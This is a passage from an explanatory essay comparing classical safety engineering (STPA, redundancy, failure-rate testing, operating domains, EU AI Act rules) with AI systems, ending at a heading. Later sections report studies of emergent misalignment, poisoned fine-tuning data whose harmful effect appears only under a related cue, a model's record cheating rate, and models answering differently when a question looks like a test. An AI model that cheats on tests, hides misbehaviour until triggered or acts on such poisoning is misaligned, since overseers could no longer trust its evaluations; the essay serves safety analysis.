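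Carlucci and colleagues did a similar analysis of a coding agent in an imaginary company, which they based on public documents from real ones. Here too, the command to stop the agent can arrive after the damage, even when every component works. Someone may see the need to stop the agent but have to wait for a decision, or the warning may be stuck in a queue.

Carlucci and colleagues combined STPA with two related methods. They used one to check published safety frameworks for missing controllers, and found that somebody had the authority to extend an agent's deployment but nobody had matching authority to cut it back. They used the other, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), to look for ways in which ordinary variation in people's work could add up to an accident, such as permission exceptions accumulating while reviewers face more and more code. FRAM normally assumes that technology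 varies little from one occasion to the next and that people vary a lot. They had to drop that assumption for the agent, so even a method designed for interactions can depend on an assumption about components that a language model doesn't meet.

Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so their findings are hypotheses about real companies. They acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly have drawn different control loops and found different hazards. They also used language models to propose and group scenarios, and they advise readers to treat the results as candidates, not a complete list.

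Other analysts are automating more of the work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to carry out STPA, and then applies STPA to the tool itself. The hazards included unlogged calls to the model and reports emailed with errors still in them. Such a tool can fill in a large table without fatigue, but the entries may be plausible ones that nobody has checked.

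### When the list of actions is open

The four questions give STPA a kind of completeness that the older methods lack for software, because a reviewer can check that all 4*n* questions have been asked for *n* commands. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for the last step too, so that reviewers can find gaps in the scenarios. But a reviewer can only check the questions against the list of commands, and can't tell from the table if a command is missing from that list.

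This is a serious problem for a capable agent. The trip can close a valve, whereas a language model that can run programs has, in a sense, one command, "run this", which covers anything a computer can do. An analyst who asks when that command would be unsafe has to think of every harmful thing a program could do. The second row of the STPA table then resembles the FMEA row for a missed person, because both are short phrases that stand for an unlimited number of cases.

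Defenders of the method can reply that the list can contain the channels through which the agent affects anything outside itself, such as writing to a file store, sending a message or changing a patient's record, instead of every action the agent might take. Engineers install these channels and can count them. Analysts can also draw a narrower boundary around the system. Rismani and colleagues found "use of the demo" too vague to analyse for an image generator, so they analysed the production and publication of one particular output, where people choose the prompt, set the filters and decide whether to publish. The clinic could likewise analyse only how its staff give medicines with the assistant's help.

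The constraints also help, because analysts derive them from losses rather than actions. Mylius starts with the hazard that the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders and derives the rule that it must not. That rule covers methods of sending data that nobody has thought of. Similarly, the 25-centimetre rule applied to every path the drone could fly, including those that surprised its makers.

The reply is convincing as long as something other than the model enforces the boundary. If the clinic's assistant can only display text, its analysts can list what may follow from a wrong answer. If the clinic later connects the assistant to its prescribing software, the analysts can add that channel and ask the four questions again. But if an agent has unrestricted access to a computer and the internet, analysts can no longer list its channels, because it can use one to open another.

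Even a countable channel can carry actions that nobody expected. In one scenario Mylius considered, an agent legitimately needs file access but also uses it for a purpose its designers hadn't foreseen. Mylius found this scenario while working through the four questions for that channel, which counts in the method's favour. But the question is only whether giving the command could do harm, and answering it took a person who knew what language models can do. Leveson and Thomas's method gives such a person a better starting point than a parts list. *Safety* warns that no hazard analysis technique can guarantee that analysts have found every hazard, and for an agent with many tools, analysts have no parts list to fall back on when they can't think of more hazards.

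## Failure rates, redundancy and proof by testing

When analysts can't list all the ways a component can fail, they may still be able to measure how often it fails. Engineers can't tell which pressure transmitters will break next month, but they can predict roughly how many will, and they can install two where one would be enough. Analysts might try the same approach with a neural network, because its error rate is the first thing its developers measure.

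### Two channels and their shared causes

Suppose a plant has two pressure trips on one line. Each trip, or channel, has its own transmitter, logic solver and valve, and either can isolate the well alone. A channel fails if any of its parts fails, so an engineer adds the parts' rates of dangerous failure. If these are 0.4 per million hours for the transmitter, 0.1 for the logic solver and 1.5 for the valve, the channel's rate λ is 2 per million hours.

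A failure of this kind stays hidden until somebody tests the channel or the pressure rises. With a full test every *T* hours, a channel that breaks stays broken for half an interval on average. If *T* is 10,000 hours (about 14 months), the probability that a channel is out of action when the plant needs it is

*p* ≈ λ*T*/2 = 0.000002 × 10,000 / 2 = 0.01

If the channels break independently, the probability that both are out of action is about *p*², or 0.0001. (The exact figure is a third higher, because both channels are most likely to be broken just before a test.) But the engineer also has to add the share β of failures that hit both channels at once, as Easton did for the transmitters:

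P(both fail) ≈ *p*² + β*p*

With β at 0.1, this comes to 0.0011. The second channel makes failure about nine times less likely, rather than a hundred times, and shared causes account for nearly all of the remaining failure probability. The pair falls in SIL 2, whereas ignoring shared causes would put it on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4.

Engineers know λ from records of many similar parts wearing out. They can also reduce β. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, accept that physical faults may be close to independent if the channels have separate housings, separate power supplies and enough shielding, but they doubt that design mistakes are independent.

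### Why software gets a procedure instead of a rate

Because a program's failures are systematic, IEC 61508 recommends methods for specifying, writing, reviewing and testing the logic solver's software, rather than requiring engineers to predict a failure rate for it. It recommends these methods more strongly as the SIL rises.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, add that software has no safety margin of the usual kind. A pipe that holds at 600 bar will hold at 550, but a program that correctly handles inputs of 400 and 450 bar may still fail at 425 if somebody wrote a special case for that value.

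The drawback is that nobody knows what rate the procedure delivers. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) call it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still can't agree on the rate. Even a perfect track record gives only limited confidence in the next product. If a company's method has produced *n* products, all good enough, and an assessor knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that the next product is good enough is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the eleventh product still has a one in twelve chance of falling short.

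According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at SIL 4, but also states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Some practitioners would not quantify software reliability at all. Littlewood and Strigini disagree, arguing that the only way to determine which practices are best is to ask which lead to fewer accidents, which is a question about probabilities.

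### Where a network fits

Like software, a detector with fixed weights makes systematic errors, so every car of that model would have missed the woman at dusk.

But engineers judge the detector by an error rate, as they would a transmitter. Butler and Finelli explain how a deterministic program can have one. Strictly, they say, reliability is meaningless for software, which either matches its specification or doesn't. The world, however, supplies inputs unpredictably. If a share *p* of inputs triggers an error, the probability of at least one error in *n* inputs is

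1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The randomness comes from what happens on the street, not from the network. People at least hope that *p* is zero for ordinary software, but nobody hopes for that with a detector. The National Academies treat significant error rates as a normal property of learned components that system designers have to plan for.

An error rate of this kind depends on both the network and the streets where it is used. Suppose the detector misses 1 percent of people in daylight and 10 percent in the dark. If one encounter in ten happens in the dark, it misses 1.9 percent overall, and if half do, it misses 5.5 percent with the same weights. Transmitters also fail more often in harsh conditions, but engineers can measure heat and vibration and correct for them. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how to describe the "stress" an environment puts on a program well enough to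 calculate its reliability in one setting from its reliability in another. The National Academies still found in 2025 that the validity of learned components depends on assumptions about future inputs that engineers can't check before deployment.

The images also come in sequences. If its errors were independent, the detector that misses 1 percent of people in single frames would have a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing someone in all ten frames of a sequence. But ten frames from one second show the same woman in the same coat, and a network that misses her in one will probably miss her in the next. Engineers therefore have to measure the miss rate per encounter rather than per frame for it to be meaningful.

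### How much testing a rate needs

Suppose a component has run for *t* hours without failing. If its true failure rate were λ, the probability of such a clean run would be e^(−λ*t*). To rule out a rate of λ or worse with confidence 1 − α, the run has to be long enough for this probability to drop to α:

*t* ≥ ln(1/α) / λ

For 95 percent confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is almost exactly 3.

| Claim | Running time without a failure |
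|---|---|
| At most one failure in 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours (3.4 years) |
| At most one failure in a million hours | 3 million hours (340 years) |
| At most one failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours (340,000 years) |

The last row is the usual requirement for catastrophic failures in airliners. Testing a thousand units in parallel would still take about 340 years, and a single failure would raise the required total from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion. Butler and Finelli similarly calculate an expected wait of 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies on test.

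Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same result from the other direction. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that it will fail within the next 1,000. After a test of that length, the person could be confident of a million hours without failure only if they were already confident before the test.

For components that act on demand, the formula gives a number of demands instead of hours, and testing is practical for modest claims. About 300 demands without a failure support the SIL 2 limit of one failure in 100. If pharmacists checked 3,000 of the clinic assistant's answers about doses and found no mistakes, the clinic could claim fewer than one wrong answer in 1,000 for questions like those in the sample. The model's developer can't draw such a sample for all the model's uses.

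Engineers can also test faster than real time. In Butler and Finelli's calculation, a system that takes one input a day, with each test lasting a tenth of a second, could in theory reach the airliner standard in about 1.3 years. A flight control system, which takes ten inputs a second, would need more than a million years. The pressure trip is closer to the first case and the detector to the second. Cheap computing has since made very long simulated tests possible, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers then have to trust the simulator and whatever decides which answers are right. Both are serious problems for the detector.

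Repairs make reliability harder to prove by testing. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can increase the failure rate by any amount, so engineers can trust a repaired program only after another long run. They also found diminishing returns from testing and repair in data from one command and control system. Its total running time was 22 times its estimated mean time to the next failure after 40 failures and repairs, and 70 times after 130. Retraining a network can be a more extensive change than repairing a program, since it can alter every weight and a repair usually alters only a few lines.

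The practical answer is to require less reliability from the component. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to provide other protection. People are still tempted to require more, however. Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system for a proposed British reactor was required to fail at most once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for a plant twenty years earlier.

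### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Redundancy could get around the testing problem if channels fail independently, because engineers could then test several channels of modest reliability separately and multiply their failure probabilities. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote, each wrong once in a million runs. If the programs fail independently, at least two are wrong together about three times in 10¹² runs, which at one run a second is one system failure in roughly 100 million hours. Without independence, the rate could be anything from zero to about one failure in a hundred hours.

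John Knight and Nancy Leveson (who later developed STAMP) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing the work with each other. The program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a reference program.

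The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the tests. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests, but this happened on 1,255. On two tests, eight programs failed together. One program failed on 323 tests, and a program from the other university failed on all of them too.

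The students had made similar mistakes without copying. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically sound but can give a wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. At least two students overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line.

Advocates of the method attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The obvious objections are that the programmers were students, there was only one problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson claimed only that several versions may be less reliable than theory predicts, not that they are useless. Other experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite support this claim. Diverse versions do better than a single one, but by much less than they would if their failures were independent.

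Keeping the teams apart can't solve this, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ be the probability that a version chosen at random fails on a particular input. For two versions developed separately,

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Suppose 1 percent of inputs are so hard that half of all versions fail on each one, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.5 percent of inputs. If their failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.0025 percent of inputs, but they actually both fail on 0.25 percent, a hundred times as often. A person in a dark coat at dusk is a hard input for any network that relies on a camera, whoever trained it.

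### How often different models make the same mistake

Language models have more in common than the students' programs did. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using two of the best models together may therefore not add much diversity.

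Majority voting also helps less when models agree on wrong answers. On questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting gives no way to tell which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

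None of these figures fits directly into the two-channel calculation, which needs the probability that both channels fail on the same input. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured that by asking pairs of models to judge the same claims and counting how often both accepted a false one. If the models' error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ,

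P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) )

For two equally reliable channels, this becomes *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). When *p* is small, this is nearly the same as the hardware formula with ρ in place of β.

Across 15 open models, the average ρ was 0.25 for written answers. Gorbett and colleagues also used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Applied to two channels that each fail once in a hundred demands, these values give:

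| Assumption | Both channels fail | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.0001 | 100 times |
| Hardware with β = 0.1 | 0.0011 | 9 times |
| Models from different families, ρ = 0.26 | 0.0027 | 3.7 times |
| Models from the same family, ρ = 0.36 | 0.0037 | 2.7 times |

The last two rows are extrapolations. The models in the study accepted something like a fifth or more of the false claims, and the correlation may be different for models that err once in a hundred times. It needn't be lower, though. For the two students' programs that failed together 323 times, ρ works out at about 0.59, although each failed less than once in a thousand tests. (Many other pairs never failed together at all.)

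In the study, pairing models from different families hardly helped. With the same probes, both models in a cross-family pair accepted 8.9 percent of false claims, compared with 9.8 percent for pairs within a family. With another type of probe, cross-family pairs did slightly worse. The models made so many errors that many would have coincided by chance. If each model erred only once in a hundred claims, correlation would account for nearly all shared errors, so real diversity would help much more if engineers could achieve it.

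A second model still has some value. With ρ at 0.26, it would correctly answer about 73 percent of the cases the first got wrong. The clinic could use one to check its assistant's doses, but a published list would be a better check because it doesn't depend on how any model was trained. Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that 61 is larger than 72, they certainly share an error. But this check can't detect errors when a model's answers don't contradict each other.

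### Waymo's 271 million miles

Operating experience has a great advantage over a test set because it includes dusk, people in dark coats and roadworks in their real proportions. Waymo has far more operating experience than it could have collected on a test track. It compares 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with human driving in the parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta where its cars operate. The cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They were in about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at human rates.

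The human figures come from police reports and mileage records for the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and adjusts for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report. Its count of its own cars' crashes includes those that other drivers caused.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, made a separate comparison using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The overall result varied between cities, from 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo quotes the institute's research chief among its research partners, so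 the two organizations have some connection, but the close agreement between the two comparisons on injuries is reassuring.

IIHS is more critical of the data. Companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo voluntarily reports its mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for its competitors. The researchers also had to remove hundreds of redundant reports and judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported. The institute's president said the reporting system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

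Another objection is that the human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on today's roads, and that no one has the mileage data to calculate a local rate for sober drivers alone. That is a fair answer, but the comparison still doesn't show that the cars drive better than a sober, attentive person.

The record covers surface streets in cities with little snow, so it isn't evidence about the freeways where cars entered closed lanes in autumn 2026. It also doesn't yet settle how the fleet compares on deaths. Americans drive very roughly 100 million miles for each road death, so by the testing formula even a perfect record would need about 300 million miles to show that a fleet does no worse. Waymo says it doesn't have enough miles for a separate result on fatalities. At an average of 20 miles an hour, its whole record comes to about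 13.6 million hours. If there had been no failures, that would support a claim of at most one failure in 4.5 million hours, far from one in a billion.

Waymo's miles come from a whole service rather than a single network. The service includes sensors, hand-written software and people who give the cars advice remotely. Waymo also pools miles from many software releases, because splitting the data would weaken the statistics. Researchers pool data on automatic emergency braking too, often combining several manufacturers' systems.

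Pooling miles across releases is reasonable for measuring how driverless cars affect road safety, but the testing formula assumes one unchanging item. On a strict reading, each release starts again at zero miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a new release causes no more serious-injury crashes than human drivers do, Waymo would need about 14 million miles without such a crash. Its cars drive millions of miles a week, so a release could reach that total if it stayed unchanged for a few weeks. For deaths, it would have to stay unchanged for more than a year.

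The pooled record best supports the claim that Waymo's process for developing and approving releases has so far produced cars that crash less than people do. Waymo uses the record in much this way. It uses a safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough before putting it on the road, and treats the mileage as a later check on that method. But the check is slow to find rare problems. An update could give every car in the fleet the same new fault, and the pooled average would barely move until the fault had caused many crashes.

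## Whether the range of behaviour is fixed in advance

A driving record, however long, covers only behaviour that has already had the chance to occur. The engineers of the pressure trip can write out the gate valve's functional envelope (its full range of behaviour) without a record, before anyone installs the valve. Neither network has an envelope this small, but the detector comes much closer than the language model.

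### What goes in and what comes out

| Component | Possible inputs | Possible outputs | What the output can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate valve | An order to close | Closing, staying open, leaking, closing when it shouldn't | Isolate the well or fail to |
| Pedestrian detector | Any camera image | Boxes with labels and probabilities | Make the car brake or not |
| Language model in a chat window | Any text | Any text | Whatever a reader does because of it |
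| Language model with tools | Any text, including the results of its own actions | Any text, including commands | Whatever the connected software can do |

The detector can receive too many different inputs to list. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible images has more than seven million digits. But the output always has the same format, and the car's software can do only a few things with it. An engineer can therefore know that the detector may miss someone, and design the rest of the car to allow for that, without knowing which people it will miss.

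A language model's output also has a fixed format, text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of 100 fragments. There are also a great many possible lists of boxes, so the size of the number isn't the problem. But the braking software turns every list of boxes into a decision about braking, whereas a reply may be a recipe, a diagnosis, a threat or, if the model has tools, a command that other software carries out.

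Once training ends, the weights fix the detector's output for every image and the probabilities from which the language model's next word is drawn. But a fixed range of behaviour helps engineers only if they can describe it before the component goes into service. They can do that for the detector's outputs, but for very little of what the language model may write.

### Closing the input side

Engineers can't list every image the camera might take, so they limit the conditions in which the system is meant to work. These stated conditions are its operating domain. For the detector, they might be streets in certain cities, by day, without snow, at under 50 kilometres an hour. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that evidence for a driving system on a highway in clear weather doesn't justify using it on city roads or in bad weather.

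The domain does for the detector roughly what a pressure rating does for a valve. Engineers can collect images, search for triggering conditions and measure how often the detector misses someone within the domain, but they make no promises about how it performs elsewhere. Regulators can also shrink the domain, as California did when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways.

A pressure rating is easier to enforce, because a gauge shows when the pressure exceeds it. The simulated delivery drone's wind limit of 4.5 metres per second also needs only an instrument. To obey a "no roadworks" condition, however, the car has to recognise roadworks through its own sensors and software, and Waymo's filing about the spring incidents gave failure to recognise a construction zone as a possible cause. A car can therefore leave its domain without detecting it. Conventional plants can do this too, as the one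 at Moerdijk did when the composition of its catalyst pellets changed.

Restricting the operating domain also doesn't fully limit the inputs a detector can receive. A rule against driving in sleet keeps the detector from encountering a man pushing a wheelbarrow through sleet, but it can still encounter him and his wheelbarrow on a dry afternoon.

### Risk without a defined use

A general-purpose language model has no such domain, or has one so broad that it excludes little. Khlaaf, writing for the security firm Trail of Bits, argues that this prevents a proper risk assessment, because risk depends on how severe and how probable a hazard is, and both depend on the use. A wrong number is harmless in a short story but could kill someone in an answer about a medicine. Because general models have so many applications, each with its own risks, Khlaaf calls evaluating their safety "intractable"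 without a defined domain.

Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness requirements, and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. Similarly, Khlaaf thinks assessors should do a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general model, and that it is unproductive to insist on first evaluating the model for every conceivable task.

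For each use, Khlaaf proposes examining the application, the people involved, the route by which harm could arise (a sensor, the training data, an interface), legally protected characteristics, and the assets at stake, then looking for hazards in their combinations. For example, a skin cancer classifier whose training images underrepresent some skin tones may classify a cancer as benign in a patient with darker skin. Khlaaf's template rates that hazard as critical in severity and probable in frequency, which would not be possible for image classification in general.

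Khlaaf agrees with Leveson that intended behaviour can cause harm, so after defining the use, an assessor still has to examine the intention. The method also leaves open how to find the probability of a hazard because, according to Khlaaf, the design of a learned model determines "only how it learns, but not what it will learn". A clinic can estimate some probabilities by checking a sample of answers, but only after it has settled what staff will ask.

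People may also use a model in ways its developer didn't expect. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) notes that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company hadn't seen as much even a year before. Users had added this use without anyone redesigning the product.

Deliberate misuse poses a different problem for Khlaaf's approach. Someone who wants help with a crime ignores the provider's statement of intended use, so the danger depends on what the model can do. This is a good reason to assess a general model's abilities as well as its uses, although an assessor can't tell from abilities alone how much harm to expect.

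### Intended purpose in European law

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to *AI Act*, a European Parliament Research briefing last updated in October 2026.

For AI systems, much depends on "intended purpose", which the Act defines as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including its context and conditions, as stated in the provider's documents (quoted in Ferrario, 2026, *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*). A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its intended purpose is on a list that includes border control, education and critical infrastructure. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, data and human oversight.

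Most of the high-risk duties, which are based on intended purpose, don't apply yet. The European Parliament adopted a package of amendments in June 2026, and Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, reports that the resulting regulation postponed the deadline for most of the listed uses to 2 December 2027. Another high-risk deadline moved to August 2028, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). However, the EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, so the authorities can already enforce the rules based on capabilities. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the amendments achieved little beyond these delays, and calls them "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026).

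Ferrario asks what the intended purpose of ChatGPT is, and suggests answering questions, automating office work, comforting someone on a bad day, or all of these. People also give it social roles, such as therapist or stern reviewer of scientific papers, and the role affects how much harm a bad reply can do. Ferrario wants providers to document these roles and list uses that don't comply. That would help an assessor more than just stating that the product is an assistant, though no list of excluded uses can be complete.

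The Act also uses intended purpose to define when an updated system counts as a new one. A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. After such a change, the provider needs a new assessment.

Ferrario illustrates the difficulty with a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, so the provider retrains the model every night for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how the system explains its results. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians think it is a different one. Under Ferrario's criterion of identity, which also includes how well a system meets its standards, the clinicians are right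 unless the original assessment covered these changes.

Ferrario also finds that the Act has no test for whether two systems on sale at the same time count as the same system. If one clinic's assistant gives a dangerous answer, the authorities need to know which other products need correcting, and those may contain the same model under different names.

Ferrario proposes combining accuracy, safety, fairness and other qualities into one overall level, and reassessing the system when that level falls below a boundary, to avoid a new assessment after every small change. A slight decline in one quality would be tolerable if the others stayed high. The approach is practical for the triage system, whose important qualities can be listed. For a language model, the overall level could stay high while the model got much worse in a way nobody was measuring.

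### Abilities that developers look for afterwards

Regulating a model by its capabilities requires knowing what they are, and developers learn this largely by testing the finished model. OpenAI says it runs each new candidate through sets of problems in mathematics, coding and conversation. For its most advanced models, it also checks whether the release could cause severe harm, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons. It publishes accounts of its safety testing for major releases in system cards. The maker of a gate valve has no equivalent check, because the valve's drawings determine what it can do.

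Developers do aim for some abilities. A company that trains a model on programming tasks expects it to program better, but has to test it to learn how much better and what else has changed. METR discovered GPT-5.6 Sol's record cheating rate through such a test, and presumably nobody at OpenAI had chosen that rate. Developers also leave some of the range open deliberately. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes solving problems that the models' creators "did not anticipate" as part of the promise of language models.

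One successful test proves that a model can do something, but a failure may have several causes. The model may lack the ability, the testers may have prompted it poorly, or the model may have responded differently because the question looked like a test. If many varied and determined attempts fail, the model is less likely to have the ability, but only to the extent that the attempts resemble whatever would bring it out.

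An experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a clean test result can be. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes and contained a deliberately poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. They then asked the model eight general questions, a hundred times each, and found no malicious answers. By the formula engineers use for failures on demand, 800 clean results support a failure rate below 0.4 percent. But when the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of the answers were malicious. The model also matched the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness.

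The formula wasn't wrong, since it applied only to questions like those in the sample. Without the training data, nobody would have had a reason to ask about fishing. The experiment concerns a tendency rather than an ability, and the researchers planted the bad recipes deliberately. But a tester looking for an unknown ability has the same problem of knowing which questions to ask.

### When a local change has distant effects

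Safety engineers have procedures for handling changes to components after assessment. If a plant replaces one make of pressure transmitter with another, engineers follow the traceability links to what the change could affect, such as the calibration procedure and the failure rate used in the safety calculation. They recheck those items, but not parts the change doesn't affect, such as the gate valve. Change control therefore assumes that engineers can trace the effects of a local change.

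Companies often change a language model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a small set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of programming help in which the code had security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and the reply didn't mention. The model then wrote insecure code, as an engineer tracing the effects of the change would have expected, but it also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

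The effect didn't appear in either of two controls. In one, the model was fine-tuned on secure code for the same requests. In the other, it was fine-tuned on the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. The flaws in the code therefore didn't fully explain the result, and the apparent intention behind them seemed to matter.

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that the original model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected after finding the answers interesting. On 48 questions registered beforehand, the rate was 6 percent.

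Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, got the same effect by training on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o trained on bad car maintenance advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, which is surprising because a grader supplies only a score, and a score contains far less information than a written example.

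Fine-tuning a model on material other than code can also make the code it writes less secure. *SoK* (2025), a study of security in AI coding tools, reports this effect in two open models, whose code still worked as well as before or better. A company that checked only whether the code worked would have approved the change.

### Whether engineers could have traced the effect

Researchers disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread, and the answer matters for change control. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found features associated with unpleasant characters. Strengthening one of them, which they call a "toxic persona", made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. If they are right, training on insecure code altered something the model uses in every kind of conversation. A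 shared power supply can similarly carry a fault between channels that are otherwise unconnected.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found evidence that such a structure exists before the fine-tuning. Removing it from the model's internal activity throughout training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random structure of the same size changed nothing. Adding it to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. But these results come from one model with 14 billion parameters, and the removal also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour. The original control also failed in this model, since training on the educational version produced at least as many misaligned answers as training on plain insecure code.

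Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. They measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training data in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across twelve combinations of model and data. Models instructed to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Changing the format of the training data but not its content, for example from advice to code, roughly halved the effect on average.

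For a safety engineer, this is the most encouraging of the explanations, because it suggests that effects could be traced by finding the prompts that lie near the new data and testing those first. This would still be much weaker than tracing a transmitter's connections. Li and colleagues report averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, using the layer of each network where the correlation was strongest, so an individual answer would be harder to predict. Distance also failed to predict what happened when they paraphrased a prompt, though a more refined measure did better.

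Schreiber and Goldstein think developers can mostly avoid the problem. They reproduced it in GPT-4o, but training on insecure code consistently caused it in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it with one random seed and not with another. The misalignment usually appeared late in training, so stopping earlier prevented it while preserving an average of 93 percent of what the model had learned about the task. In a few cases the loss was greater, up to a quarter of what the model had learned.

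Other remedies also work on the usual questions. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 good examples were enough to reverse the misalignment. But Dubiński and colleagues tested similar remedies with questions that resembled the training data. In one experiment they trained GPT-4o on a mix of one-fifth insecure code and four-fifths ordinary helpful conversations. It then gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 percent of ordinary questions, but to 22.3 percent of requests that resembled the coding examples. When training on insecure code alone was followed by training on 10,000 good examples, the rate on requests like the coding examples was only 0.41 percent, but this was still about ten times the rate on ordinary questions. Even after training on the educational control, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when a question had a similar educational framing, though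 GPT-4o did so only 0.3 percent of the time.

These experiments show that engineers can't limit retesting to the subject of a change. Even the FAA's rule of repeating assurance after every retraining may not be enough, because the assessment may not include a question that would reveal the effect. The experiments were small and used deliberately bad data, so they don't show that ordinary fine-tuning makes models malicious.

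### An update that passed its tests

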